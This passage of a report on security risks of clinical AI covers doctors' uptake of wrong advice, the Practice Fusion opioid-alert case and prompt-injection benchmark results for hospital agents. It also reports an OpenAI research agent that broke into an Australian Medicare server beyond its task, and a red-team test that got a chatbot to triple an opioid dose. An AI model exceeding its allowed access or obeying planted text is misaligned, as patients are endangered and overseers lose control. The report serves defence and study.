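If a doctor plans to give 10 units of insulin, the tool suggests 20 and the doctor orders 14, the weight is 0.4. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of general practitioners estimating cancer risk with AI, in which the average was about 0.54. The intensive care physicians moved too, even though they stopped most of the unsafe doses. Their dose of the blood-pressure drug shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. (Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice than after safe advice.)

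Partial acceptance can also protect patients. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases based on real patients. Each case had 14 to 16 possible treatments, which five experts had rated. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose one of the best treatments 56.3% of the time. They would have done so 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the recommendation. When the advice was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, and that treatment was often better.

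Physicians with AI advice chose the exact treatment it recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without AI. This is good evidence that physicians don't simply obey, but it doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good, and their overall performance was not significantly better than the 47.1% that physicians achieved alone.

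Another group of clinicians in the study was told only which treatments to avoid. When that advice was poor, they chose the treatments they were told to avoid 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without AI. An attacker could therefore steer patients away from a good drug without recommending a bad one. A false warning may also be harder for a doctor to dismiss because it looks like caution.

### What later checks catch

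After the doctor signs, the order-entry software may raise its own alert. American hospitals test this software by entering prescriptions for invented patients, based on orders that have harmed real patients. In *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018*, published in 2020, Classen and colleagues analysed results from more than 2,300 hospitals. The average system flagged 53.9% of the dangerous orders in 2009 and 65.6% in 2018, when about a third still drew no warning.

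The average combines very different results for basic and advanced checks. In 2018, systems caught 85.6% of problems that needed only basic checks, such as a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, but 46.1% of those that needed advanced checks, such as comparing a drug with a laboratory result. So the software is fairly likely to catch the amoxicillin if the allergy is still in the record, and much less likely to catch a dose that is wrong for the patient's kidneys. A warning also doesn't block the order, and doctors override most warnings. Their habit of ignoring alerts does not protect against bad AI advice, and it weakens one of the checks that might have caught it.

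After a doctor orders a drug, pharmacists and nurses may still catch an error. In *Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events*, a 1995 study of two Boston hospitals, Bates and colleagues found that staff intercepted 48% of the harmful or potentially harmful errors that arose when a doctor ordered a drug, but none of those that arose when a nurse gave it. Pharmacists can prevent more harm if they take part before the doctor decides. In *Pharmacist Participation on Physician Rounds and Adverse Drug Events in the Intensive Care Unit*, from 1999, Leape and colleagues found that preventable harm from drug orders fell by 66% in a unit where a pharmacist joined the ward rounds. Both studies are old, and hospitals now use far more software, but the results give an idea of how much harm these checks can prevent.

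As a rough estimate, if doctors follow wrong advice 35% of the time and later checks stop half of the resulting orders, about one in six wrong recommendations reach the patient. The real figure could be well above or below this. The estimate treats the two steps as independent, but a mistake plausible enough to convince the doctor is also more likely to convince the pharmacist.

### Errors that nobody designed to be believed

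The biggest gap in this research is that the wrong advice rarely came from someone trying to get a doctor to accept it. In several studies, including those by Chanda, Rosbach, Spitzer and Sivaraman, the models made their own mistakes. In others, researchers introduced the errors, such as a wrong mammogram category or an extreme dose. An adversary would choose errors that doctors are likely to accept.

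The experiments suggest that such an error would be close to the right answer, come with a source that appears to support it, and be part of a finished draft from a tool with a good record. The doctor reading it would have little experience of the condition, which may be common, given how many OpenEvidence searches fall outside the physician's own specialty. There is some evidence for each of these features, but none of these studies combined them all, so acceptance could be considerably higher than 35% or 54%.

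The rate in a real attack could also be lower. Someone who plants a sentence in a referral letter doesn't choose how the model words its advice or which doctor reads it, and many real attackers are clumsy. The participants mostly judged written cases or single images, with no patient to examine and no colleague to ask, and they may have taken less care than they would with a real patient. Most of them also gave a diagnosis rather than signing an order, and a doctor may hesitate more over an order.

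These experiments provide almost no evidence about whether a commercial sponsor could influence what doctors prescribe. They all score answers against an expert standard, so they would miss a sponsor steering doctors from one acceptable drug to another, since neither choice is a mistake. To measure this influence, researchers would have to vary which drug the tool favours and count what the doctors prescribe.

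## Documented cases, from Practice Fusion onward

A commercial sponsor has used clinical software to try to change what doctors prescribe. From July 2016 to spring 2019, doctors who used records software from Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, saw a pain alert that an opioid maker had paid for and helped design. The alert used fixed rules, not a language model, and clinicians signed every order. The opioid maker paid for its influence and did not break into the software. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an intruder changing a patient's treatment by altering a clinical AI system.

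### The deal

Practice Fusion accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) as true under an agreement to defer its prosecution. The document refers to the drug company only as "Pharma Co. X", but prosecutors later named it as Purdue Pharma, the seller of OxyContin, in the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*. OxyContin, Purdue's leading product, is an extended-release opioid, a highly addictive type of painkiller that acts over many hours. Its label reserved it for severe, round-the-clock pain that other treatments could not control.

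Practice Fusion gave away its health record software and earned part of its income by charging drug companies to create alerts. When it began talking with the opioid maker Purdue in 2013, the two companies discussed a tool to help doctors screen patients for a history of substance abuse, but they never built it. By March 2015, a Practice Fusion sales representative was telling colleagues that the average dose of Purdue's leading opioid was falling because doctors had become hesitant about high doses. Practice Fusion treated this as an opportunity and proposed an alert based on the "brand objectives" of Purdue's three extended-release opioids. The alert would target patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for Purdue.

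In April 2015, Practice Fusion forecast that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it in person. Purdue expected a lower return, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's (2020) criminal charges. Purdue estimated that 22,500 patients would switch to extended-release opioids and that it would earn about $2 for every dollar it spent. It later cut the expected return to $1.31 per dollar.

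Practice Fusion and Purdue signed a contract in March 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $959,700 from its marketing department, with $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for a study of past data. Practice Fusion admitted that it had offered a study partly to make the deal look like a medical project. Under the contract, the work was to follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of any particular Purdue product. But a summary of the first design call defined success as more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs, with the word "appropriately" added in capitals.

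### What the doctor saw

Purdue's marketers helped decide which treatments the alert would list. In January 2016, its director of electronic marketing asked for a box that doctors could tick when they started an extended-release opioid, hoping this would make them reconsider the patient's treatment. Five days later, a Practice Fusion salesman sent back a draft that listed these drugs as a treatment option. Neither man was a physician, and the Practice Fusion chief medical officer who approved the change had no experience of treating pain with these drugs.

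The finished software had three prompts. The first asked the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer pain questionnaire if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third appeared for patients with repeated high scores or a completed questionnaire for chronic pain, and told the doctor to create a treatment plan from a menu. The menu included physical therapy, ordinary painkillers such as acetaminophen, surgery, referral to a specialist, and opioids, with "long-acting/extended release" in brackets.

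The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had published guidelines on opioids for chronic pain in March 2016, almost four months before the alert went live. Staff at both companies read the guidelines while designing the alert but left the recommendations out of it.

| CDC guidelines | The alert |
|---|---|
| Prefer treatments other than opioids for chronic pain | Listed opioids on equal terms with other treatments |
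| Start with immediate-release opioids | Offered extended-release opioids to patients who had never taken an opioid |
| Reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain, after at least a week of daily immediate-release opioids | Offered them for less than severe pain, and for separate episodes of short-term pain |

The alert worked by drawing doctors' attention to pain and placing dangerous opioids among ordinary options, without explaining when each was suitable. Opioids do treat some kinds of pain, so the menu contained no plainly false statement for a doctor to reject. The companies presented the alert as objective medical guidance, so doctors also had no reason to discount it as advertising.

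Purdue's marketers could influence prescribing without the right to prescribe, so the case resembles clinical privilege escalation. But unlike Hardy's compiler, which was a confused deputy, Practice Fusion knew whose interests the alert served, and the two companies misled the doctors.

### How many prescriptions changed

By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients, and 97,000 healthcare providers had seen it. In December 2016, Practice Fusion told Purdue that it saw "a general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids, especially in emergency medicine, orthopedics and pain medicine. By spring 2019, the alert had appeared about 230 million times.

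Practice Fusion also admitted that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The comparison was not randomised, and the admission does not give the size of the difference. Two of the three prompts appeared only for patients with repeated or chronic pain. Doctors with many such patients would therefore have seen more prompts, and would probably have prescribed more opioids even if the prompts had no effect. A dermatologist who had used the software for five years did not recall such an alert, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors*. She may have had few patients who triggered it.

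The claim that the alert caused "tens of thousands" of additional prescriptions is a plausible allegation from the criminal charges. Prosecutors inferred it from the higher prescribing rate, so it has the same weakness. Practice Fusion did not admit it, and under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the company would have had to admit it in court only if it broke the agreement and failed to fix the breach.

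A poster that the two companies presented at a public symposium doesn't settle whether the alert increased opioid prescribing, because they did not analyse actual prescriptions for it. The poster showed that the share of treatment plans listing opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%, which seems to suggest that prescribing did not increase. However, providers who received the alert were also recording between 4,800 and 6,300 more plans a month than those who did not. If the total number of plans rose by more than about 64%, the number listing opioids went up even though their share fell.

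If the prosecutors were right, 230 million alerts led to between 20,000 and 90,000 extra prescriptions, or one for every 2,600 to 11,500 alerts. That rate is far below the rates at which clinicians adopted wrong advice in experiments, although many of these alerts only asked for a pain score. An effect this small would be almost impossible to notice in one practice, but across a national product it could still expose thousands of people to an addictive drug.

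The companies had reasons to stop. Practice Fusion's own data showed that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain afterwards, the lowest figure among five types of drug. Patients with the worst pain may be the most likely to get these drugs, so this doesn't prove that the drugs worked badly. But it gave the companies no medical reason to encourage their use. At the December 2016 meeting, a Purdue lawyer pointed out that the alert had not had a proper legal review and considered pausing it, but it ran for more than two years after that.

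### The penalty and the independent review

In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million: a criminal fine of $25.4 million, forfeiture of the $959,700 that Purdue had paid, and $118.6 million to settle civil claims. The case was the first criminal action against a supplier of electronic health records, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. In November 2020, Purdue pleaded guilty to conspiring with Practice Fusion. Purdue's chairman admitted in court that one purpose of the alert was to increase sales of the company's extended-release opioids, according to the Justice Department.

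Besides the pain alert, the $145 million covered civil claims that Practice Fusion had obtained certification for its software dishonestly and had taken kickbacks for thirteen other sponsored alerts. The civil settlement lists all fourteen alleged arrangements, including the one with Purdue, between November 2013 and August 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that drug companies helped choose the guidelines behind the alerts, set the conditions that triggered them and sometimes drafted the text. Practice Fusion admitted only to the opioid arrangement, and no court ruled on the others.

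For three years, Practice Fusion also had to pay an independent organisation to review and approve every sponsored alert before doctors saw it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020) required the reviewers to use medical experts with no financial ties to the sponsor. The experts had to make sure that each alert was medically appropriate and commercially neutral.

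Such a review would very likely have stopped the pain alert, because every doctor saw the same menu and an expert could have compared it with the CDC guidelines in an afternoon. The same method would work less well for a language model, which writes a new answer to each question, so reviewers could only check a sample. A slight preference for one acceptable drug might not show up unless the sample was large.

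Prosecutors also alleged that Practice Fusion had given the oversight organisation too little access to information and witnesses, had not paid some of its expenses, and had failed to replace it after it resigned. Practice Fusion denied the allegations but paid $200,000 and accepted eleven more weeks of supervision, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement & Release Agreement* (2022) included no admission of a breach and set April 13, 2023 as the end of the supervision. The oversight requirement applied only to Practice Fusion, so it never covered the AI tools that other companies sell today.

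### Confirmed attacks by intruders

An attack on a clinical AI system counts as confirmed here only if an unauthorized person altered the system or the information it used, and a patient's treatment changed as a result. No publicly known case seems to meet both conditions. Researchers have shown every step of such an attack, but mostly in tests and on separate systems.

None of the closest real cases shows an intruder changing a patient's treatment. The attacks that VulnCheck saw on OpenEMR hit decoy servers with no patients, and the Veradigm theft involved no clinical data, according to the company. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaws behind the 2026 imaging recalls. In the Practice Fusion case, the alert came from the supplier itself, and nobody has publicly shown that a particular patient received an opioid because of it.

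### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an AI agent broke into a government health system in Australia. The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released in November.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and found a way to run instructions on the server through its public web interface, without an account or password. The agent retrieved both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) also reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

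There is no sign that the breach affected anyone's treatment. The agent entered a service that reports statistics, not the records that doctors use to treat patients. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted any data. These assurances came from the company responsible for the agent, which documented the incident almost two months after it happened.

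The test file shows that the agent could write to the server as well as read from it. Similar access to a server that supplied data to a clinical tool might have let an agent change a blood result or an allergy record. The agent's task involved only research, so the case also suggests that hospitals need to protect their systems from AI agents that exceed their instructions, even when no human attacker is involved.

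The response was slow. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff did not see it until the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. The government ordered a review of its own preparations, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

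### How much could go unreported

The lack of confirmed cases may mean such attacks are rare. Criminals can make money more easily by stealing data or locking hospitals out of their computers than by changing a prescription. Until recently there were also few clinical AI systems to attack, and systems that act without a clinician's signature, such as Doctronic's in Utah, are still uncommon.

A successful attack might easily stay hidden. The order would carry a valid signature, and staff who noticed a strange recommendation would probably blame an ordinary model error. A patient who got worse might have done so anyway. Even if investigators found the tampering, they would have to show that it had changed the doctor's decision. Prosecutors in the Practice Fusion case had the companies' emails, but the strongest support for their estimate was a difference in prescribing rates. They could still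 bring charges because American law makes the kickback a crime whether or not it changes a prescription.

Companies may also have reasons to keep quiet. Practice Fusion repeatedly told investigators that it had found nothing troubling, and prosecutors considered its cooperation so poor that they continued part of their investigation in secret. Purdue's main contact at the company, a sales executive, later admitted deleting hundreds of relevant files. Practice Fusion removed its sponsored alerts only after prosecutors told it in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges.

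The absence of documented attacks is stronger evidence that attacks are rare if a large share of them become public. If each attack had an independent 50% chance of becoming public, five attacks would all stay hidden only about 3% of the time. If the chance were 5%, even twenty attacks would all stay hidden about 36% of the time. Nobody knows the true figure, and it surely varies with the attack. If a popular tool began recommending thalidomide to pregnant women, the news would probably spread within days. A small change in how often a tool suggested one antibiotic over another might never become public. The record is therefore fairly good evidence against frequent, obvious attacks but weak evidence about subtle ones.

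It is also too early to expect many subtle cases to have surfaced. More than three and a half years passed between the launch of Practice Fusion's alert and the public announcement of the case. Clinical AI tools came into wide use only recently, and OpenEvidence had hardly any users at the start of 2024. If a similar scheme had begun in a clinical AI tool in January 2025 and took as long to surface, it would become public in the summer of 2028.

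## AI systems that can write orders or renew prescriptions

When a tool only advises, an attacker who changes its output still needs a clinician to act on it, and clinicians often refuse. An agent that can write orders doesn't need a clinician to act, because its output is a request that another program carries out using the permissions the hospital gave the agent. In a simulated hospital, planted text made most of the tested agents prescribe needlessly expensive drugs. The pilot systems that handle real prescriptions in Utah have much narrower powers, and in April 2026 a physician was still approving every renewal in the first pilot.

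### From the chart to the order

A language model can only produce text. To let it act, developers give it a list of tools and the format for requesting each one. When the model writes a request in that format, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of these tool-using models, or agents, includes tools that read laboratory results, notes and current medicines, and others that create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gives its agents nine tools for reading the record and three for writing to it.

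Suppose the doctor treating the woman with pneumonia tells an agent to start a suitable antibiotic.

1. The agent requests her allergies, kidney results, medicines and recent notes. The record system checks the agent's credentials and sends them.
2. The software adds all of this to the model's input. One of the notes is a letter from another clinic, with a planted sentence that favours a particular drug.
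3. The model chooses that drug and writes a request for an order, giving the patient, the drug and the dose.
4. The software around the model attaches the agent's credentials and passes the request to the record system.
5. The record system confirms that the agent may create orders, and creates this one.

The agent becomes a confused deputy at step 3, when it uses the hospital's authority to carry out the letter writer's choice of drug. The record system can't detect this at step 5, because the credentials are genuine and the request doesn't show where that choice came from. The operating system in Hardy's story had the same problem with the compiler.

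Whether a doctor reviews an agent's order before it takes effect depends on how the hospital has set up the agent. In FHIR, the data standard that PhysicianBench uses, a medication order has a status, such as draft or active. A draft waits for a doctor's signature, while an active order goes straight to the pharmacy, so only the pharmacist and the nurse can still stop it. If an agent can message patients, it could also tell one to stop taking a medicine, which would bypass even those checks because there would be no order to review.

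### Attacks in a simulated hospital

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how often attackers could misuse an agent's tools. Their platform simulates more than 50 services, including a hospital where agents diagnose patients, plan treatment and prepare bills. They counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action took place in the simulated system.

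In a direct attack, the user is the attacker. In an indirect attack, an honest user gives the agent a normal task, but something the agent reads, such as a record or a tool description, contains hostile text. Two of the eight kinds of harm involved the choice of drug, and the table shows how often attacks of those two kinds succeeded.

| Model | Needlessly expensive drug, indirect | Needlessly expensive drug, direct | Drug the patient is allergic to, indirect | Drug the patient is allergic to, direct |
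|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.7% | 83.3% | 30.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 76.7% | 10.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.0% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.7% | 93.3% | 43.3% | 66.7% |

The percentages are consistent with about 30 cases each, so a single case changes a figure by more than three points.

A commercial sponsor would want an agent to prescribe expensive drugs. Indirect attacks that tried to make an agent order an absurd number of tests almost always failed. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because such behaviour is obviously abnormal, while one costly drug or scan is easy to justify. In one example, attackers added a false hospital rule to a tool's description. An agent running on GPT-5.4 then ordered a colonoscopy and an MRI scan for a patient with haemorrhoids, which the researchers considered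 unnecessary. The agent had diagnosed the haemorrhoids correctly, so someone who checked only the diagnosis would have found nothing wrong.

When a user told the agent to prescribe a drug despite the patient's allergy, without trying to deceive it, the models in the table did so in 31% to 67% of cases, though they refused every plain request to collect unnecessary personal information. Doctors sometimes override a recorded allergy, for example after a mild reaction long ago, so not every such order would be a mistake. But an agent that accepts this instruction from a doctor will probably also accept it from someone else using the doctor's account.

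Across all eight kinds of harm, direct attacks on these five models succeeded 55% to 75% of the time, compared with 17% to 52% for indirect ones. This difference matters more in a service for patients, where anyone who signs up can try a direct attack. The user of a hospital agent is normally a clinician who can already prescribe, so a direct attack there requires a dishonest insider or a stolen login.

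Chen and colleagues also found that a newer model did far more of the ordinary medical work correctly but was not much more secure. They compared GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in the same agent software, OpenAI's Agents SDK. Their results for another agent program, OpenClaw, include a larger improvement.

| Agent software and model | Ordinary medical tasks completed | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded |
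|---|---|---|---|
| Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 66.3% | 47.2% | 71.1% |
| Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 37.5% | 60.4% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 68.4% | 48.2% | 43.1% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 91.0% | 19.1% | 30.4% |

GPT-5.4 completed 93.5% of the treatment-planning tasks, up from 53.7% for GPT-5.2, while the success rate of attacks fell by about ten percentage points. With GPT-5.5, the success rate of indirect attacks fell by more than half. Better models can be much safer, but a hospital can't infer that a model is safer from how well it does ordinary work. Almost one in five indirect attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.5, and hospitals are likely to trust a more capable agent with more tasks.

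The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Direct attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 71.1% of the time in one program and 43.1% in the other. Elsewhere in the benchmark, the researchers often saw agents carry out a harmful action and then refuse it. They suspect this happens because some agent software sends several tool requests at once. In a hospital, the refusal might appear on the screen after the order had reached the pharmacy.

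These figures come from attacks that an automated attacker refined for up to ten rounds each against an agent running on GPT-5.1. The researchers kept only the attacks that worked, then used them on the other models. That selection makes the attacks stronger than average, so the figures don't estimate how often a typical attacker would succeed. Someone who refined the attacks against the actual target might do better still. Developers have also released newer models since May.

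### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Doctronic's system in Utah has far less freedom than these agents. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) puts its formulary at 190 common drugs, while Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives 192. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements for the pilot, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

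The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out each step of a prescription renewal. An outside company verifies the patient's identity. The patient sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name on it to the patient. It queries Surescripts, a network that carries prescriptions between doctors and pharmacies. If Surescripts has a more recent prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in the patient's health, then either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

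This design limits what an attacker can do. The AI can't start a drug or change a dose, so a manipulated conversation can lead only to a renewal the patient shouldn't get or the loss of one the patient needs. Either could still do harm, because the formulary includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Taking them can be dangerous for someone who has started to bleed, and stopping them can be dangerous for someone at risk of a stroke.

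The patient interview is the weakest part of the process. Surescripts can confirm the dose, but the AI depends largely on the patient to report new symptoms. A patient who wants to keep taking a drug could lie about them, which takes no technical skill. Doctors have the same problem, and Doctronic points out in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient.

Each renewal also uses a physician's authority, because every prescription in the pilots is issued under a human physician's licence, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agreement protects Doctronic's physicians from certain disciplinary action when they rely on the AI and contribute only their names to the renewals. If a patient deceived the AI once it was working alone, the pharmacist would receive an authorisation in the name of a doctor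 who had never seen the case. The agreement does require Doctronic to tell pharmacists which renewals came from the AI, and pharmacists can send any of them to a physician.

### When physicians stop checking every renewal

In April 2026, three or four months after the pilot began, a physician still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Nolan's article says the launch put AI in charge of prescribing with "no doctor required", but that was the plan for later stages.

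The letter was a reply to the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the request. They objected that the state had not consulted them before making the agreement, and warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years if nobody reassessed them. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every decision. The board has only an advisory role, but some of its members now meet regularly with the state's AI office to discuss proposed pilots.

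The state requires physicians to approve every renewal in advance only during the first stage. Under the original agreement, they would do so for the first 250 patients, review renewals afterwards for the next 1,000, and then check 5% to 10% each month. The state later tightened the first stage, so that each group of drugs must reach 250 prescriptions and get the office's approval before moving to the second. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that such stages make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

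If physicians found no serious mistakes in 250 reviewed prescriptions, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. Most of the patients in that sample would also be honest. The agreement's benchmarks measure how often physicians agree with the AI, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but not what happens when a patient tries to deceive the system. In the last stage, a manipulated renewal would have at most a one-in-ten chance of review, and the reviewing physician might see only the patient's false answers.

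About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When Doctronic's physicians disagreed with the AI, the company rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at most. These results are encouraging for the AI under physician oversight, but they don't show what would have happened without that oversight.

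### The test of Doctronic's public chatbot

Researchers at the security company Mindgard got Doctronic's public chatbot to put a tripled dose of the opioid OxyContin into a note meant for a physician. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* first reported this in March 2026. Mindgard sells tools for testing AI systems, so it benefits from publicity about such flaws. Mindgard said it had warned Doctronic in January and that Doctronic's support desk had twice marked the problem as resolved, although the flaws remained after the first time.

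Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle replied in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* that Mindgard had not tested the system used in Utah, which has a different structure. He said the Utah system takes the drug from the patient's medical records and can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed. It checks doses against outside clinical databases and sends unusual cases to a physician. Doctronic excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin, whatever a conversation or note contains. Pavelle accepted that people can make a chatbot produce unsafe text, but said the text doesn't authorise a prescription.

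If the Utah system works as he describes, the same manipulation could not have produced a tripled opioid prescription there, because the drug isn't on the list, the AI can't raise a dose, and the dose comes from a source the patient doesn't control. Outsiders can verify some of these claims more easily than others.

- **A separate system.** Mindgard said it could neither prove nor disprove that another version of the chatbot existed. The state supports Doctronic's account, but members of the public can't inspect the software. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) calls the difference reassuring but not conclusive.
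- **Renewals only.** Anyone can read this limit in the agreement, though not in the code. Pharmacists provide a partial check, because they know which prescriptions come from the AI and might notice a new drug or a changed dose.
- **No controlled drugs.** The state publishes the formulary, so anyone can go through it. The original list included a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming. The state has since removed it, along with the heart drug flecainide.
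- **Outside databases.** The agreement requires the Surescripts query. Pavelle also says that the system uses a commercial database, First Databank, to check for drug interactions. Only Doctronic and the state are in a position to confirm that these checks run every time and that the AI can't bypass them.

The state says it audits the pilots and verifies key figures in the companies' monthly reports. It reviewed Mindgard's findings and concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". That conclusion does not cover users who attack the system, but the state also said that hard stops prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs.

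The public chatbot remains a concern even if the Utah system is secure. Pavelle stressed that Mindgard's manipulation affected a single session, but a note from a session can outlast it if someone saves the note in the patient's record. Doctronic told Axios that a licensed physician reviews every prescription nationwide, which should stop a tripled dose the first time. If the physician declines to prescribe but doesn't correct the note, the next doctor may read the false dose as part of the patient's history. A hospital that admits the patient a year later might prescribe that dose to avoid withdrawal.

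The note also hides where the claim came from. In the MedMisBench tests, a false claim misled models far more often when it seemed to come from a discharge note than when it appeared as the patient's own belief. A chatbot that turns a patient's false claim into a clinical note could make it more likely to mislead a model that reads the note.

### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah went beyond renewals by approving three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The pilots include postpartum physical therapy as well as prescribing (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician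 experiment expands*).

One of the new pilots lets an AI from Nolla Health diagnose mild acne and prescribe a drug the patient has not had before. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says oversight of clinical pilots usually loosens in stages. At first, clinicians review the AI's work before it affects patients. The AI moves to lighter monitoring only after it has agreed with them often enough, and it cannot advance if it misses a benchmark.

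Unlike Doctronic's AI, Nolla's decides which drug a patient gets, because no earlier prescription limits its choice. A false description of the patient's skin or medical history could therefore change that decision. To limit the consequences, the state relies on a list of pre-approved drugs that includes only treatments applied to the skin. This excludes isotretinoin, an acne capsule that can cause severe birth defects. A patient who deceived the system would most likely get an unsuitable cream.

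Limiting the model to a list of drugs would do less to stop a commercial sponsor, who could make it favour one of two similar creams on the list without breaking the agreement.

### Insulin pumps that set the dose

Software already doses some patients without anyone approving each dose. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, and a program uses the readings to adjust an insulin pump. The FDA approved the first such system in 2016. In 2019, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues published a trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes. Participants who used an automated system spent 71% of their time in the target glucose range, up from 61% before the trial. The comparison group stayed at 59%.

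These programs have built-in limits. One of them, Control-IQ, stops the background flow of insulin when it predicts that glucose will fall below 70 mg/dL. If it predicts a level above 180, it can give a correction dose, but at most once an hour and only 60% of the amount that the usual formula gives:

correction dose = 0.6 × (predicted glucose − 110) ÷ correction factor

The correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. Suppose one unit lowers it by 50 mg/dL, and a faulty or hacked sensor leads the program to predict 210 when the true level is a steady 110. With the limit, the program gives 1.2 units, which would still lower the patient's glucose to about 50, low enough to need sugar at once. Without the limit, the full dose of 2 units would lower it to about 10, which could be fatal.

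Such limits may not help if an attacker can bypass the program. In 2019, the FDA warned that someone nearby could connect wirelessly to certain older Medtronic insulin pumps and change their settings, which could make the pumps deliver too much insulin. Medtronic recalled the pumps, and the FDA knew of no patients harmed.

An insulin program is much harder to mislead than a language-model agent. It controls a single drug and works from glucose readings and a few settings, so a sentence in a referral letter can't change its dose. The patient can also often feel low blood sugar coming on and check it with a finger-prick test, which doesn't depend on the sensor. The woman with pneumonia has no comparable way to tell that an agent has ordered the wrong antibiotic.

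## Limiting what the AI system is permitted to do

A hospital can't count on a model to ignore planted text, or on its staff to notice tampering. It is safer to assume that an attacker can make the model produce any output, and to limit what the worst output could do to a patient. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets a strict version of this aim: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any harmful action.

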